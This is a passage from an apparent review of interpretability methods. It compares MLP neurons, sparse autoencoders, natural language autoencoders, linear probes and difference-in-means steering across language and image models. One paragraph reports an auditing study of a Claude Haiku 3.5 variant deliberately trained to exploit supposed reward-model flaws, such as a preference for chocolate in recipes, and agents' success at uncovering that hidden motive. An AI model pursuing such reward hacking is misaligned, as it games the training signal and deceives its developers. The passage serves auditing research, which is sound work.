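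For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures make sense given the neuron's history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

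Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's written description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage, though this test is fairly easy because the alternative passages were random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for describing language model computations. If so, the extra training an SAE requires may bring less benefit than its users expect.

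These language model results come from text, while Cammarata's image results come from classifiers that generate no text. Pach and colleagues compared SAE features with "neurons" in CLIP's image encoder, and about 90% of the features had higher monosemanticity scores even when the SAE was no wider than the layer. But their "neurons" were single coordinates of the residual stream or of the encoder's output, so the comparison doesn't test whether MLP neurons, the kind studied by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues, are interpretable.

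SAEs are still useful in multimodal models. In LLaVA, visual information enters the language model through the projector and moves between tokens through attention, so the language model's MLP neurons do not produce it. An SAE on the residual stream can decompose that information directly. Neurons can show how each MLP responds to it, but this requires examining them over many layers. Researchers may be able to use both SAEs and neurons, since Neuronpedia, the site whose SAE labels VISTA uses, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026.

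### Would explanations in words do as well?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone. They minimise

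average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This loss does not require the text to be readable, so they first trained both copies on summaries of the text each activation came from. After further training by reinforcement learning, the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In one comparison of NLAs with SAEs, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with an NLA could discover this motive even without the training data, but an SAE did not reliably help. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that reward models are biased. The comparison somewhat favours the NLA because it started as a copy of the altered model, while the SAE was trained only on general text. In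 earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included documents about those flaws.

NLA descriptions can also be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that SAEs and linear probes are simple linear operations, which presumably makes them less likely to introduce false details. The researchers also used SAE features to check an NLA's explanation of why a model had ignored a calculator's result.

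The other main argument for SAEs is that they need less computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing all 576 visual tokens of one picture at one layer would take about 288,000 tokens of text, whereas an SAE needs a few matrix operations. An NLA for images would also need new starting data, because a patch has no preceding text to summarise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained and tested theirs on text, so we don't yet know how often it would describe a patch correctly. Anthropic, where they work, is also still working on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new variant and calls SAEs a valuable tool.

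### Would probes or average differences do as well?

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, two much simpler methods are available. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. It learns a direction w and predicts that the concept is present when w·x is above some threshold. A difference-in-means direction needs no training at all:

v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

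Both methods depend on the choice of examples. Suppose pictures with dogs contain 4 units of "dog" and 3 of "grass" on average, while the other pictures contain none of "dog" and 1 of "grass". The difference is 4 units of "dog" and 2 of "grass", so adding it to a picture may also add grass. This problem would go away if both sets of pictures had equal amounts of grass on average. An SAE may separate dogs from grass without labelled examples, and it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, its dog feature may represent only one breed.

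Kravets and colleagues left difference-in-means out of their experiment because, according to them, Pach and colleagues had shown that SAE directions beat it for both inserting and removing concepts. Kravets and colleagues give no figures for this comparison. The clearest evidence for a model given images favours the simpler method. When Batra and colleagues steered PaliGemma 2, directions based on average activations produced most of the gain in spatial accuracy, and including an SAE feature's direction added little. The SAE also helped them choose which layers to intervene in, so its full contribution was somewhat larger.

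A fair comparison would steer one ordinary multimodal model on the same set of images with four kinds of direction: an SAE feature, the output direction of an MLP neuron, a difference in means and a random direction. Researchers would tune the steering strength for each method on a separate set of images, because the same multiple can be too weak for one method and damage the model's answers with another. They could then compare how often each method changes the target object when all four produce invented details at the same rate.
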